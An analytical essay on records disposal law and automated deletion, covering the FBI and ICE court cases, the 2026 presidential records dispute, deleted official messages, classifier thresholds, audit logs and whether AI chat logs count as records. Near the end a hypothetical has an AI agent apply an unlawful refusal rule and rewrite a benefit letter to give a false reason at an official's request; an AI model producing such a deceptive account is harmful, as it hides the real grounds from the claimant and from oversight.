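In *American Friends Service Committee v. Webster* (1983), the D.C. Circuit held that researchers and people the FBI had investigated could sue over the disposal of its records, since nobody can read a file once it is destroyed. The judges thought Congress had known that agencies have "a built-in incentive to dispose of records relating to 'mistakes'".

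Under the law, the archivist must decide whether records have enough "administrative, legal, research, or other value" to keep. Agency heads must preserve the information that people directly affected by the agency's work need to protect their legal and financial rights. In its disposal requests of 1975 and 1976, the longest of which ran to about 150 words, the FBI addressed only its own possible needs. The court held that the archivist had to examine such requests critically, and that someone had to explain why each kind of record was not worth keeping for historians or for the people in the files. The FBI could keep summaries instead of its raw notes if it could explain why the summaries were enough.

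A 1977 schedule for headquarters files was better, but it still took no account of the legal rights of the people affected and gave no reason for leaving 18 types of file out of its general rules. It also let staff destroy "transitory documents", such as teletypes and memoranda, once other papers contained their substance, without considering whether the originals might be evidence.

The ruling also had limits that matter for software. The judges held that the archivist did not have to open any files, because the law says only that the archivist "may" inspect them. The archivist needed approval from the FBI's director or the president to inspect tax, grand jury and electronic surveillance records. Greene had found the FBI's descriptions of its files "in some respects incorrect, and in all respects unverified". After the appeal, the FBI had to write fuller descriptions, but the law still did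 not require anyone to compare them with the files.

### Reading a sample of the files

In this case archivists did read the files. Greene gave them full access in June 1981, in one of the orders the government later appealed, and they finished their review that year. According to the US National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, which covers the project's own papers, the review was the most elaborate and expensive appraisal in the agency's history. A team of 17 examined 16,750 computer-selected case files from headquarters, seven field offices and two FBI offices abroad. They rated each file's research value as high, medium, low or none, and noted details such as whether the case had involved an informant.

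The FBI sorted its files into about 200 classes, mostly by type of crime, so the team read about 84 files per class on average. If 84 files from a class contained nothing of value, up to 3.5% of that class could still have been valuable, at the 95% confidence level. A sample of that size could easily have missed a famous case. The project's director therefore wrote to scholarly associations and university departments to ask which cases were important enough to keep even if the rest of their class was destroyed. The team collected about 4,000 cards of suggestions from scholars, archivists and others, and checked them against the FBI's index.

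Greene accepted the schedule in September 1986, seven years after the suit began. The National Archives and the FBI agreed in 2000 that permanent case files would move to the archive 25 years after each case closed.

The archivists kept the minutes of the team's meetings and a database of its ratings, but marked the paper forms for destruction. Reviewers had written comments on about 40% of the forms, and the database did not include those comments. Anyone who now doubts a rating can see the team's general reasoning but probably not why a reviewer thought a particular file worthless.

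### Detention records and public comment

Unlike the FBI's critics, outsiders can now object to a schedule before any records are destroyed under it, because NARA publishes notices and accepts comments for 45 days.

In December 2019 NARA approved a schedule for records held by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains migrants, including records of deaths, sexual assaults and civil rights violations in detention. The watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) and others sued, arguing that NARA had not properly assessed the records' research and historical value, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. National Archives*.

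In *CREW v. ICE Memorandum Opinion* (2021), Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia largely agreed with the plaintiffs. He held that NARA had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered the records' research value or properly addressed public comments. He cancelled the disposal schedule for five of the six kinds of record at issue, including files on sexual abuse, deaths and solitary confinement, and sent those parts back to NARA to reconsider.

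ICE had no further business use for these records, and agencies are most willing to dispose of records at that point. The ruling obliged NARA to consider separately whether historians and other researchers might want them. NARA could have approved the same retention periods again with better reasons, but unscheduled records count as permanent, so the ruling protected the files in the meantime.

In May 2021 the American Historical Association (2021) and other groups also cited the ruling to oppose another schedule, which Customs and Border Protection had proposed for records that included misconduct files and a log of sexual abuse allegations.

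Public comment works best when the name of a class of records makes its importance obvious. People could see why researchers might want ICE death reviews without opening one. If the same evidence had been in a class called "routine correspondence", a reader of the notice would have had no reason to object. The British Public Records Act gives the public no comparable right to comment.

### The dispute over presidential records

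Both American cases depended on how an agency had applied the law. In 2026 the government argued that one of the records laws was itself invalid.

Congress passed the Presidential Records Act in 1978, after the Watergate scandal, to make a president's official records public property. A sitting president may dispose of records that no longer have value after asking for the Archivist's written views. The Archivist can object and delay the disposal by alerting Congress, but cannot veto it.

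In April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion that the Act was unconstitutional and that President Trump did not have to comply with it. The opinion, written by T. Elliot Gaiser, calls the Act "untethered from any valid and identifiable legislative purpose" (Good Morning America, 2026). According to Johnson's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026), the administration holds that White House papers belong to Trump.

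American Oversight (2026), a group that sues for government records, announced a lawsuit with the American Historical Association on 7 April, within days of the opinion. CREW and the Freedom of the Press Foundation filed another, and Judge John Bates in Washington was assigned both cases.

On 20 May, Bates ordered White House staff to comply with the Act while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026), he reasoned that Congress can regulate government property and organise the internal workings of the executive branch, and that the government has a property interest in what its officials create. The groups regularly request presidential records, and Bates saw a "substantial risk" that the White House was failing to preserve them, or soon would be.

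The order took effect on 26 May. It covers the National Security Council, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the president's other advisers, but CBS News (2026) notes that it does not cover Trump or Vice President Vance. If Trump texts Wiles, she must keep her copy. If he writes a note and shows it to nobody, the order does not apply to it, though the Act does, assuming the Act is valid.

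The government appealed. Dollard and Abufarha report in *American Historical Association v. Trump* (2026) that the rest of the case is on hold until the appeal ends, but that the order stays in force and the plaintiffs can still ask Bates to enforce it. The government filed its brief on 13 July and the plaintiffs replied on 19 August. A week later, lawmakers, national security veterans and former Archivists filed three briefs supporting the order, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026).

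At the 16 October hearing, the judges pressed the government's lawyer to say where the president's control over his papers would end (Law360, *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*, 2026). One judge called the government's position "sad", according to Raw Story's *Judge rips Trump DOJ lawyer to his face over ‘sad’ push* (2026), which relies on a *New York Times* report. News outlets had reported no ruling by early December, and the case could still go to the Supreme Court.

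The 2026 dispute shows why it matters that private groups can sue, because the Justice Department had told the president he could ignore the law. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that only the attorney general could use the federal records laws to recover papers that an official had removed. The case was about transcripts of Henry Kissinger's telephone calls, which he had given to the Library of Congress. Three years later, in the FBI case, the appeals court refused to extend that rule to the destruction of records, partly because the FBI belongs to the Justice Department, which was unlikely to sue itself.

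If the government won, a president would be free to decide which White House records to keep, and there would be no schedule for anyone to challenge. The ruling would not directly affect the schedules of agencies like ICE, which come under a different law.

### Messages too unimportant to register

Even a sound disposal schedule covers only documents that somebody treats as records. Early in 2021 it emerged that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had been exchanging text messages with Albert Bourla, head of Pfizer, while the Commission was negotiating to buy COVID-19 vaccines. Matina Stevi, a *New York Times* journalist, asked for all their texts from 1 January 2021 to 11 May 2022. The Commission said it did not have them.

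Under its internal rules, staff have to register a document only if it contains "important information which is not short-lived" (Access Info, 2025). Nobody had registered the texts, so a search of registered documents would not have found them, whatever they contained. The people who sent or received a message are also the first to judge whether it meets this test.

The General Court of the European Union's *Stevi and NYT v. European Commission* (2025) annulled the Commission's refusal to give a journalist access to text messages. EU courts normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it says it does not hold a document. Stevi and her newspaper overturned that presumption with evidence that the messages had been exchanged, including interviews with both participants. The Commission then had to explain plausibly why it had no messages. According to the Court of Justice of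 the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-36/23* (2025), the Commission had not made clear whether anyone had deleted the texts, whether a phone had deleted them automatically, or whether von der Leyen had changed phones. It also had not given a plausible reason for treating messages about buying vaccines as unimportant.

The judgment helped later requesters, because an EU institution can no longer close a request just by saying that it doesn't have the document. But Stevi could rebut the Commission only because two well-known people had talked publicly about their texts. Most people who ask for a deleted message have no such evidence that it existed. The court also left the registration test unchanged.

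British Columbia had a similar problem with email. In October 2015 Elizabeth Denham, the province's information and privacy commissioner, published a report on three complaints about requests for government records. Her later summary, *Statement from B.C. Privacy Commissioner regarding David Loukidelis’ report to government* (Denham, 2015), lists negligent searches, a failure to keep emails, and wilful destruction of records in response to requests. These involved two ministries and the office of the premier, the head of the provincial government.

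*Access Denied* (2015), a report by the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, found that some government staff had been "triple deleting" emails. They moved an email to the deleted folder, emptied the folder, and then purged the copy that the system held for recovery. Government rules allowed staff to delete "transitory" records, and some had treated emails as transitory because they were emails. The report concluded that a record's content and context decide whether it is transitory, not its form.

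British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner asked the provincial government to change its software so that employees could not permanently delete, or "triple delete", email, and to train them in what "transitory" meant. She also called for laws requiring officials to document key decisions and penalising improper destruction of records (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia, 2015). The government then commissioned a review from David Loukidelis, one of her predecessors. He told it to stop triple deleting but said it need not save all of the hundreds of millions of emails it received each year, comparing that to hoarding (The Canadian Press, *B.C. Privacy Report Recommends Government Stop Triple Deleting Its Emails*, 2015).

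Loukidelis was right that any workable policy needs an exception for trivial messages. The FBI had one in 1977 and the Commission has one now. But officials can apply it alone, to messages about their own conduct, and leave no trace of the decision. That is why Denham's technical fix was her strongest proposal. If staff cannot permanently delete an email, someone else can dispute whether it was trivial.

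### Rules inside the software

Software that looks for redundant, outdated or trivial files applies the same exception to millions of files at once. Under a published schedule, routine correspondence may be kept for two years, but the software's settings determine which emails count as routine, and an agency can change those settings without amending the schedule.

Suppose a detention agency has a schedule that keeps detainees' complaints for 25 years and routine correspondence for two. It holds 100,000 emails, of which 2,000 are complaints. A trained classifier gives each email a score between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles a complaint, and the agency keeps every email that scores above a threshold. The results might look like this:

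| Threshold | Complaints kept 25 years | Complaints destroyed after 2 years | Routine emails wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,960 | 40 | 9,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,800 | 200 | 3,000 |
| 0.8 | 1,200 | 800 | 300 |

A manager who keeps finding lunch invitations among the complaints might raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. That would cut the retention period for 600 complaints from 25 years to two. If the agency had proposed the same change in its schedule, NARA would have had to publish a notice and consider comments. The manager could raise the threshold in a minute, and no one outside the agency would know.

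The choice of training examples has a similar effect. FBI field offices sent headquarters only what would help its staff enforce the law and make decisions, so the headquarters files lacked much of what researchers later wanted. If the detention agency's staff label as complaints only the cases they had to act on, the classifier will learn to miss the complaints they ignored. An outside reader of the schedule would not see this, because the schedule lists only "complaints".

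Britain's Cabinet Office adjusts its own word list and sets its own 1% error limit, and its own governance board approved the list. Its entry in the public register of algorithms describes the method in some detail, which is more than most institutions publish, but outsiders can't tell from it how many files of a particular kind the tool would destroy.

### Whether written rules are easier to contest

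Supporters of automation can fairly argue that a word list or a set of instructions is much easier to challenge than an official's private judgement. Staff in British Columbia who decided that an email was transitory destroyed it without recording a reason. But a court can order a department to disclose a word list, and an expert can run the list on a sample of files and count what it would delete.

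Software also needs the kind of detailed rules that American judges had to demand from the FBI. The 1977 schedule listed five general tests for keeping an investigative file but described selection as "basically a matter of informed judgment". Greene thought the tests too vague, though the appeals court accepted them. Two agents could have read them differently for years without anyone noticing. A program applies its rule in a form that people can test. If the FBI's sample of 16,750 files were digital, a critic could test several versions of a rule on it in an afternoon.

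A department can give a language model the published line of its disposal schedule, so that the public comments on the same words that the software applies. In practice, the department will usually add instructions, as the New Zealand museum Te Papa did when its model kept inventing classes. Those instructions are also in plain language, so a historian could spot a bad one without a programmer's help if the department keeps and discloses them.

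Outsiders can challenge a disposal rule or decision only if they know about it. The challengers in these cases started from a published notice, newspaper stories, interviews or a refused request, and none from an institution's internal settings. If an institution doesn't publish a threshold, outsiders will find it about as hard to challenge as a deletion that was never recorded.

Publishing everything could help staff game the software. An official who knows that "admin" and "template" count towards deletion could add them to an awkward file's name. The risk seems modest where officials can already delete the file themselves, but it would matter in a system that prevents this. A department could show the full list to the national archive and its auditors, and publish how many files of each kind it tested and how many the software got wrong.

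Even simple schedules usually take NARA months to approve, and a department may need to retune its software for each new collection, so NARA could not approve every adjustment the same way. It could approve a minimum detection rate for each class of records. The detention agency might have to show that its classifier finds at least 95% of complaints. A random sample of about 3,000 emails should contain about 60 complaints, and if the classifier found all of them, the agency could be 95% confident that it met the minimum. The agency would probably want a larger sample, so that a good classifier could still pass after missing one or two complaints.

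The agency could then adjust the threshold as often as it liked, as long as each version passed a fresh test. In the table, thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8 would both fall short of the 95% minimum. Lowering that minimum to 80% would require a notice and 45 days for comment because, like a change to the schedule, it would reduce how long some complaints are kept. NARA would also have to explain why the lower figure was acceptable to researchers and to the people who had complained. Courts required this kind of reasoning in the FBI and ICE cases.

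American law probably doesn't require any of this. If the archivist can approve a schedule without opening the files, he or she can presumably approve one without testing the software that applies it. An archivist who accepted an agency's word that its classifier worked would be relying on the agency's description of its files, as the archivists who dealt with the FBI did in 1975.

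## Whether a deletion can be checked afterwards

When archivists reviewed the FBI's case files in 1981, the bureau had already destroyed most of the material in its field offices. The archivists could identify worthless files that the FBI had kept, but they could not check whether it had destroyed valuable ones. Institutions that delete files by software have the same difficulty, because staff cannot open a deleted file to see whether it contained a warning.

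### What software learns from the files that survive

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, whose main example was bail. A court learns whether defendants return for trial only if the judge releases them. Nobody finds out what the detained defendants would have done, and the released ones are not a random sample of all the defendants the judge saw.

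D'Amour encountered the problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed whether a program was right to recommend refusing a loan that staff had granted, but not whether it was right to recommend granting one that staff had refused, because there were no repayments to check.

Suppose a ministry replaces its word list with a better classifier. If the classifier would delete a file that the word list kept, staff can read the file and decide. But if the ministry also runs the classifier over the saved titles of its deleted files, and it picks out 100,000 files as worth keeping, staff can no longer read them to check. Without further assumptions, the ministry can say only that the word list was wrong about somewhere between 0 and 100,000 of them.

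Retraining can make this worse. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 warnings about defects, of which 400 contain the word "safety" and 600 are tentative questions like the engineer's email about bolts. The word list keeps the 400 and deletes the 600. Staff then label the surviving files, train a classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. Every surviving warning contains "safety", so the classifier learns to rely on that word. It finds every warning in the test files, and staff report 100% recall. On new files with the same mix of warnings as the original collection, its recall would be about 40%.

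Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to cases that resemble the missing ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that this often fails with selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates only under two assumptions: that missing outcomes resemble known ones among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case had some chance of acceptance. A word list with a fixed threshold breaks the second assumption because it marks every file of certain kinds for deletion, so the ministry has no surviving tentative warnings to give extra weight to.

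Researchers have proposed partial remedies. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the cases that the most lenient decision-makers accepted, then let the program reject some of them until it is as strict as the other decision-makers. A ministry could similarly test its software on files from a ministry that does similar work but deletes much less. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' decisions as labels where the experts consistently agree. That would work for lunch menus, but experts can also agree on questionable deletions, as when British reviewers agreed that files useful only for family history should be destroyed.

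An archivist can read a file at any time before its deletion, whereas a judge can find out what a defendant would do on release only by releasing the defendant. Uncertainty about what the file contained begins only when the institution destroys the last copy.

### What an auditor could learn from the Cabinet Office's safeguards

The Cabinet Office keeps a deletion report, the code and word list behind it, and an email giving permission. Suppose its tool had deleted the engineer's email, "Quick question", from the folder "Bridge repair/Misc", and an auditor investigated the deletion years later.

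The deletion report begins as a list of files that the tool recommends deleting, and staff should add details of what they actually deleted. If those details include each file's name and path, an auditor could establish that an email had existed and when it was deleted, but not what it said. Some file names are even less helpful, such as "dneowfjeiofsnco238fekrn34", the Cabinet Office's example of a database file.

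The department could improve the report by adding a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If a copy of the email turned up in somebody's old mailbox, the auditor could confirm that it matched the deleted file by comparing their hashes. At 32 bytes each, hashes for all 1,663,180 files in the first batch would take up about 53 megabytes.

The saved code and word list could show the auditor why the tool had chosen the file. With a copy of the email, the auditor could confirm that it contained "admin", "stuff" and "template" but no value term. The Cabinet Office says it could use this material to justify a deletion in response to an appeal or an information request. The material would explain the tool's decision just as clearly if the word list were bad.

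The auditor could not reliably recalculate the email's score from the code alone, because the score depends on how rare each word was in the whole collection. In the simplified calculation given earlier, the email scored 0.16 in a collection of a million files. Suppose the tool then deleted 300,000 files, including most of those containing ROT terms, leaving "admin" in 7,000 files and the other two words in 700 each. The same email would now score 0.25. With a threshold of 0.2, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the tool had marked the email for deletion. The department could prevent this by saving the number of files, their average length and the number containing each term, which would fit in a small spreadsheet.

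The code also covers only what the tool did. The auditor would need a separate record of the folders archivists removed by hand before the tool ran.

The departmental records officer's emailed permission would show who had approved the batch and when. That is an improvement on the Department of Health's dockets, which didn't show who had ordered the destruction of the blood safety files. But the email would not show whether the officer had opened any of the files or understood the error rate. The department also has to store the email with the deletion report. If it stayed only in the officer's mailbox, it could be deleted under the Cabinet Office's own rules twelve months after the officer left, or after seven years for a director.

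Deletion is permanent, and the Cabinet Office states that this makes an appeal impossible. The Cabinet Office also deletes the temporary copy that the tool makes in the supplier's system. An auditor could check that neither the Cabinet Office's system nor the supplier's still held the email, which matters for data protection, but could not recover it.

The department's test results would also be useful if the auditor could check the labels behind them. *AI Insights* tells departments to record the results of tests but to dispose of sample files securely when they no longer need them for development, testing or record-keeping. If a department keeps only the figure of 0.6%, nobody can later check whether the reviewers labelled the sample correctly.

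### How long disposal logs last

The Lord Chancellor's earlier code of practice advised British public bodies to keep, ideally, some evidence of destruction indefinitely, because the fact that a record once existed may be relevant. Each body could decide how much detail to keep, and for how long, based on its view of the costs and risks. The code's replacement, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Code of Practice on the management of records* (2021), requires public bodies to record their disposal decisions, but allows them to explain a missing file by pointing either to a record of its destruction or just to their policy.

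Under British rules, disposal logs are largely meant to show that destruction was routine. It is a criminal offence to destroy requested information to avoid releasing it, and *Retention and destruction of information*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, describes a consistently applied disposal schedule as a defence. A log can provide that defence without helping an auditor judge whether the files were worthless.

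NARA's *General Records Schedule 4.1* (2023) requires American agencies to keep disposal authorisations and reports for at least six years after the work is finished. It allows them to destroy logs and lists that control temporary records "when no longer needed", though NARA discourages agencies from using that instruction in their own schedules. NARA's *GRS Status Updates* (2026) does not list Schedule 4.1 among those under revision in June.

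Disputes can take much longer than six years to emerge. If the asylum office destroyed the journalist's recording in 2030 and kept its disposal report for six years, the report could be gone by 2036, four years before the court discovered the interpreter's mistake. The Infected Blood Inquiry's 2024 report drew on dockets from 1993.

The National Archives of Australia's *AFDA Express Version 2 Technology & Information Management* (2022) counts a list of destroyed records among an agency's significant control records if the agency has not noted the destruction in its main register.

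At 300 bytes an entry, a log of the Cabinet Office's first batch would take up only about half a gigabyte, so saving storage is not a good reason to destroy logs. Protecting personal data is a better reason, since a file name such as "Grievance, J. Patel" reveals something about a person even after the file has gone. Great Yarmouth Borough Council, an English local authority, wants its destruction records to identify what it destroyed but not ordinarily to contain personal data. Those aims conflict when a file name includes a person's name. The council could replace the name with a code and close the log to the public.

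More detailed logs may also come under different rules. *AI Insights* suggests keeping a summary of each destroyed site or folder, with the reason for its disposal. The American schedule excludes logs with abstracts that could serve as a source of information on their own, so an agency that added such summaries would probably need a new schedule for its log and would have to treat the log as permanent until it got one.

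### Waiting before deletion

An institution could move files out of use and delete them only after a fixed period, so that anyone who noticed they were gone could object. With a one-year delay, the police, who noticed their loss in two days, could have recovered their records without backups, and the Danish commission's request to stop deletion would have come in time to save the prime minister's texts. The landing cards would still have been lost, because the public did not learn of their destruction for eight years.

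A waiting period adds little to storage costs, but the institution holds unwanted personal data for longer and may have to search it to answer information requests. Its main weakness is that it may end before anyone misses the files.

Microsoft's *Disposition of content*, the instructions for a widely used records system, shows that an item may pass a review before deletion without anyone examining it. An organisation can require up to five stages of review, but it can also switch on automatic approval, which takes effect after 7 to 365 days (14 by default). If no reviewer acts in that time at the final stage, the system permanently deletes the item. Reviewers can also approve a deletion even if they don't have permission to see the item's contents.

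Suppose 50,000 files have waited a month for review and an administrator turns on automatic approval for files that have waited 14 days. Microsoft warns that the system will treat all of them as approved, because it counts from the day each file became ready for review. The log uses the same type of entry for approvals by a person and by the timer, so an auditor has to read the details of each entry to tell them apart.

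### Keeping a random 1%

An institution can estimate how many valuable files it has destroyed by keeping a random sample of the files marked for deletion. Random sampling gives every file some chance of survival, which a fixed threshold does not. Unlike the samples that staff read before deletion, people can return to this one years later with new questions.

A random 1% sample of the Cabinet Office's 1,663,180 deleted files would contain about 16,600. The department estimates that one reviewer can read 200,000 files a year, so one person could read the sample in about a month. Suppose 0.6% of the deleted files, or 9,979, were valuable and should have been kept. The sample would contain about 100 of them. If later reviewers found exactly 100, they could be 95% confident that between about 8,100 and 12,200 valuable files had been deleted.

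Reviewers could also work out what share of its valuable files the department had lost. The kept files still exist, so reviewers can sample them at any time to estimate how many are valuable. If the estimate were 245,000, the loss would be about 4%.

If the reviewers wrongly marked 1% of the worthless files as valuable, they would add about 165 files to the 100 they had marked correctly. A second archivist could recheck those 265 files in a few hours, but would have to read the rest of the sample to find valuable files the reviewers had missed.

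The sample is much less useful for a single rare subject. Suppose an inquiry wants to know how many files about blood safety the department wrongly deleted:

| Valuable files deleted on the subject | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains none | Likely estimate if reviewers find the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.14 | 87% | cannot find a fraction of a file |
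| 100 | 1 | 37% | 3 to 560 |
| 200 | 2 | 13% | 24 to 720 |
| 1,000 | 10 | less than 0.01% | 480 to 1,840 |

If the reviewers found no blood safety files in the sample, they could be 95% confident only that the department had deleted fewer than about 300, which would not reassure an inquiry looking for 14 volumes. Keeping 10% of blood safety files would raise the chance of saving at least one of the 14 from 13% to 77%, but the department would have to know in advance that the subject would matter. It could instead keep a higher share of small classes and of files that scored close to the threshold, then allow for the different sampling rates when calculating totals.

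The department also has to choose between keeping single files and whole folders. A single file, like the manager's note about medical reports, may make little sense by itself. Keeping a random 1% of folders would preserve the context of each surviving file, but if the 14 volumes shared a folder, there would be a 99% chance of losing them all. Estimates of the total would also usually be less precise, because files in the same folder tend to be alike.

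Later reviewers may also disagree with the department's old priorities. They should therefore judge each file by the rules in force at the time, to check whether the software followed its instructions, and then by their own rules, to see what was lost because of those instructions.

A sample can also improve the next version of the software. In the example of the 600 deleted warnings, the sample would preserve about six. Those alone would be too few to train a classifier, but staff who noticed them could search the remaining files for similar messages.

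Someone might remove an awkward file from the sample. To make that detectable, The National Archives could choose a random starting number after the department had fixed its deletion list. The department's computer would use that number to pick the sample. An auditor could repeat the selection from the log and check that all 16,600 files were there.

Even if an institution keeps an honestly drawn 1% sample of the files it deletes, someone who needs a particular wrongly deleted record has only a 1% chance of finding it there.

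### The personal data in the sample

A data protection officer could reasonably object that the department would be keeping thousands of people's details to check its own work, even though it has decided it no longer needs these files. The law on storage limitation applies to 16,600 files as much as to a million.

Keeping a sample to measure the error rate arguably serves a statistical purpose, for which the law allows longer storage. But a regulator might ask why the department couldn't read the sample before deletion and then destroy it.

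The department could destroy the sample of files after review and keep only the reviewers' verdicts, which would be enough to estimate the overall error rate. But if an inquiry asked about blood safety ten years later, nobody could check the verdicts on those files unless the reviewers had also recorded each file's subject. The department could instead set a later date for destroying the sample and have another body hold it in encrypted form until then.

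If the asylum office deleted all but a random 1% of ten years' interview recordings, a thief would get 2,000 interviews instead of 200,000, and the journalist's cousin would have a 1% chance of being among the people exposed. If the interpreter had made the same mistake in 300 interviews, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one recording survived to prove it. The journalist's own recording would probably be gone, but if the log showed which interpreter had worked on each case, the court could order the office to reconsider all 300.

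The people in the sample would bear a risk to protect everyone else. That seems acceptable for ordinary office files, because most contain little that could hurt anyone. For asylum interviews, the office should probably review its sample before deletion and keep the reviewers' verdicts, unless an independent archive can hold the recordings.

### Saving the software and its training labels

*AI Insights* recommends version control for both the software and the collections it has processed, so that staff can tell which version handled which files. A word list is easy to save and a classifier is only slightly harder, but an auditor also needs the classifier's training examples to see why it learned to reject something. Those examples are copies of real files, so keeping them raises the same privacy objection as keeping the sample.

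A language model that a supplier runs on its own computers is the hardest to preserve, because the supplier may change or withdraw it. The department could save the instructions it gave the model and the model's answer for every file, but might have no way to test what the same model would have done with different instructions. Using a model that the department can download avoids this, but the department would have to store the model and keep hardware that can run it.

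The National Archives' *Introduction to the Digital Appraisal, Selection and Sensitivity Review Maturity Assessment Tool* advises departments to keep records of what their software produced and to consider selecting the algorithm itself for transfer to the archive. Historians could then examine the rules that shaped the collection, but they would still need the deleted files, or a sample of them, to find out how well those rules had worked.

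### Legal holds that override the software

Australian agencies must not destroy records covered by a National Archives of Australia disposal freeze until the freeze ends. They must also keep anything reasonably likely to be needed as evidence in a current or future court case. Software can enforce a freeze on a list of files, but a person has to recognise that a case is likely.

A person also has to turn an order such as "keep everything about blood safety" into a list of files. Suppose 2,000 files are relevant and a search finds 90% of them. The other 200 stay unprotected, and if the software marks files for deletion at the Cabinet Office's rate of about one in three, roughly 65 of them will be deleted. The department can avoid this by suspending deletion for the whole collection until the inquiry ends, but it would then hold more than a million unwanted files, possibly for years.

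The Cabinet Office deleted its first files about three weeks after approving its word list. A hold that arrived in those weeks would not have changed a deletion list that staff had already drawn up. The system should therefore check every file against the current holds immediately before deleting it, and stop if it cannot read the holds. A hold should also cover training examples, held-back samples and any copies in a supplier's system, since one of those may be the last copy.

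### Publishing how the system works

The National Archives treats a published description of a department's algorithm as a sign of good practice. The description lets outsiders question the error rate, but it takes some staff time to write, and a detailed one may help officials disguise files they want deleted.

Publication helps outsiders prevent a mistaken deletion only if it comes beforehand. The Cabinet Office first published its entry in the government's register of algorithms on 29 February 2024, nineteen months after its first deletions.

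## Whether the traces of AI use are kept as records

When officials work with AI, some of the best evidence of how they reached a decision may never become a record, because it sits in a chat window or a supplier's log.

The refused disability claim shows what an institution can lose this way. Suppose the office uses an AI agent, a program that opens files and works through several steps on its own. The regional manager types the unlawful rule against medical reports more than six months old into the agent's standing instructions instead of emailing it to staff. The agent reads the man's claim form and a seven-month-old doctor's report, recommends refusal, and drafts a letter that gives the report's age as the reason. An official worries that the man will appeal and types, "Don't mention the date. Say the evidence doesn't show he can't work." The agent rewrites the letter, and the official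 approves it 40 seconds later.

The letter now gives the man a false reason. The real reason appears only in the standing instructions, the agent's recommendation, the first draft and the official's prompt, so his chance of proving it depends on whether the office has to keep any of them.

### The American guidance

Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that AI tools had more than 3.4 million users across the US government by May 2026. On 21 August NARA gave agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), which starts from the principle that using an AI platform does not by itself create a record.

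Under the Act, information that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business is a record only if the agency keeps it, or has good reason to keep it, as evidence of its activities or for the data in it. NARA tells agencies to consider circumstances such as whether staff used the material for official business, relied on it to make a decision, circulated it, or saved it in an agency system. NARA does not say how many of these are enough, and it leaves the decision mainly to each agency.

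NARA reads the word "receive" narrowly. If ChatGPT or Claude produces an answer and the supplier merely stores it, the agency has not necessarily received it. That usually happens when somebody downloads the answer, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes. The guidance gives examples on both sides:

| Probably a record | Probably not a record |
|---|---|
| A prompt that staff save in an agency system and circulate, or use for an official purpose | Answers that nobody acts on |
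| An AI summary of a meeting that staff circulate or treat as the official minutes | Meeting notes that only jog the user's memory |
| A log that the agency captures and uses in an investigation | A log that an employee keeps for convenience |
| Code or a model that the agency writes or pays for | Off-the-shelf software such as ChatGPT or Gemini |
| Copies of agency records used to train AI | Data that the agency must return to the seller after training |

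An agency may decide that staff who answer freedom of information requests must save the prompts they used to search for documents, because the agency may later have to explain the search to a court.

Logs of AI use, which NARA calls audit trails, can become records after they are created. In one NARA scenario, an employee turns on her log while she explores topics for a white paper, then changes the subject and never uses the answers. The log is probably her personal file. In the other, an agency logs everything its staff do on its AI platform. That log is not a record just because the agency keeps it, but it becomes one when the security department copies part of it to investigate an employee.

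This rule is workable if an investigation starts soon, but agencies can dispose of non-records without an approved schedule, so the log may be gone before anyone has a reason to capture it. NARA also notes that some products let users switch off logging, and it does not tell agencies to prevent this. Google's staff could similarly switch off their chat history.

Even when material counts as a record, an agency may not have to keep it for long. NARA points agencies to two categories in a general schedule. A transitory record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days and does not need for financial or legal obligations, and staff may destroy it when they no longer need it. An intermediary record is one they use to create a later record, and they may destroy it as soon as the later one exists. Any other record follows the usual schedule for its type, whether or not AI was used, so an email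 that AI drafted follows the schedule for emails.

The agent's recommendation and first draft both look like intermediary records, because staff used them to produce the final letter. But the general schedule excludes from both categories any records that an agency needs as evidence of decision-making, a condition the guidance leaves out of its summary. An office that read only the summary could delete the recommendation right after sending the letter and believe it had followed the rules.

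### Whether prompts are like rough notes

The best argument for NARA's reading is that most prompts resemble things officials have never had to file. People use a chatbot to find a word, test a half-formed idea or look something up, as they once used a notepad or a dictionary. When a broadcaster asked more than two dozen Pennsylvania state agencies for staff members' ChatGPT logs, the governor's office refused, arguing that the logs were notes. A February 2026 ruling by the state's open records agency will probably keep many such conversations out of public view, according to WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026).

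The volume is also large. If each of the 3.4 million federal users sent ten prompts a working day, they would send about 8.5 billion a year, nearly as many as the documents the British government was estimated to add each year. Staff who expected strangers to read every question might also stop asking, or ask on their own phones.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decisions from oversight. The benefit refusal supports their objection. Rough notes contain an official's own thoughts, and a court can at least question the official about those, but the agent's recommendation did not come from the official. If a junior colleague had emailed the same recommendation, it would clearly be a record.

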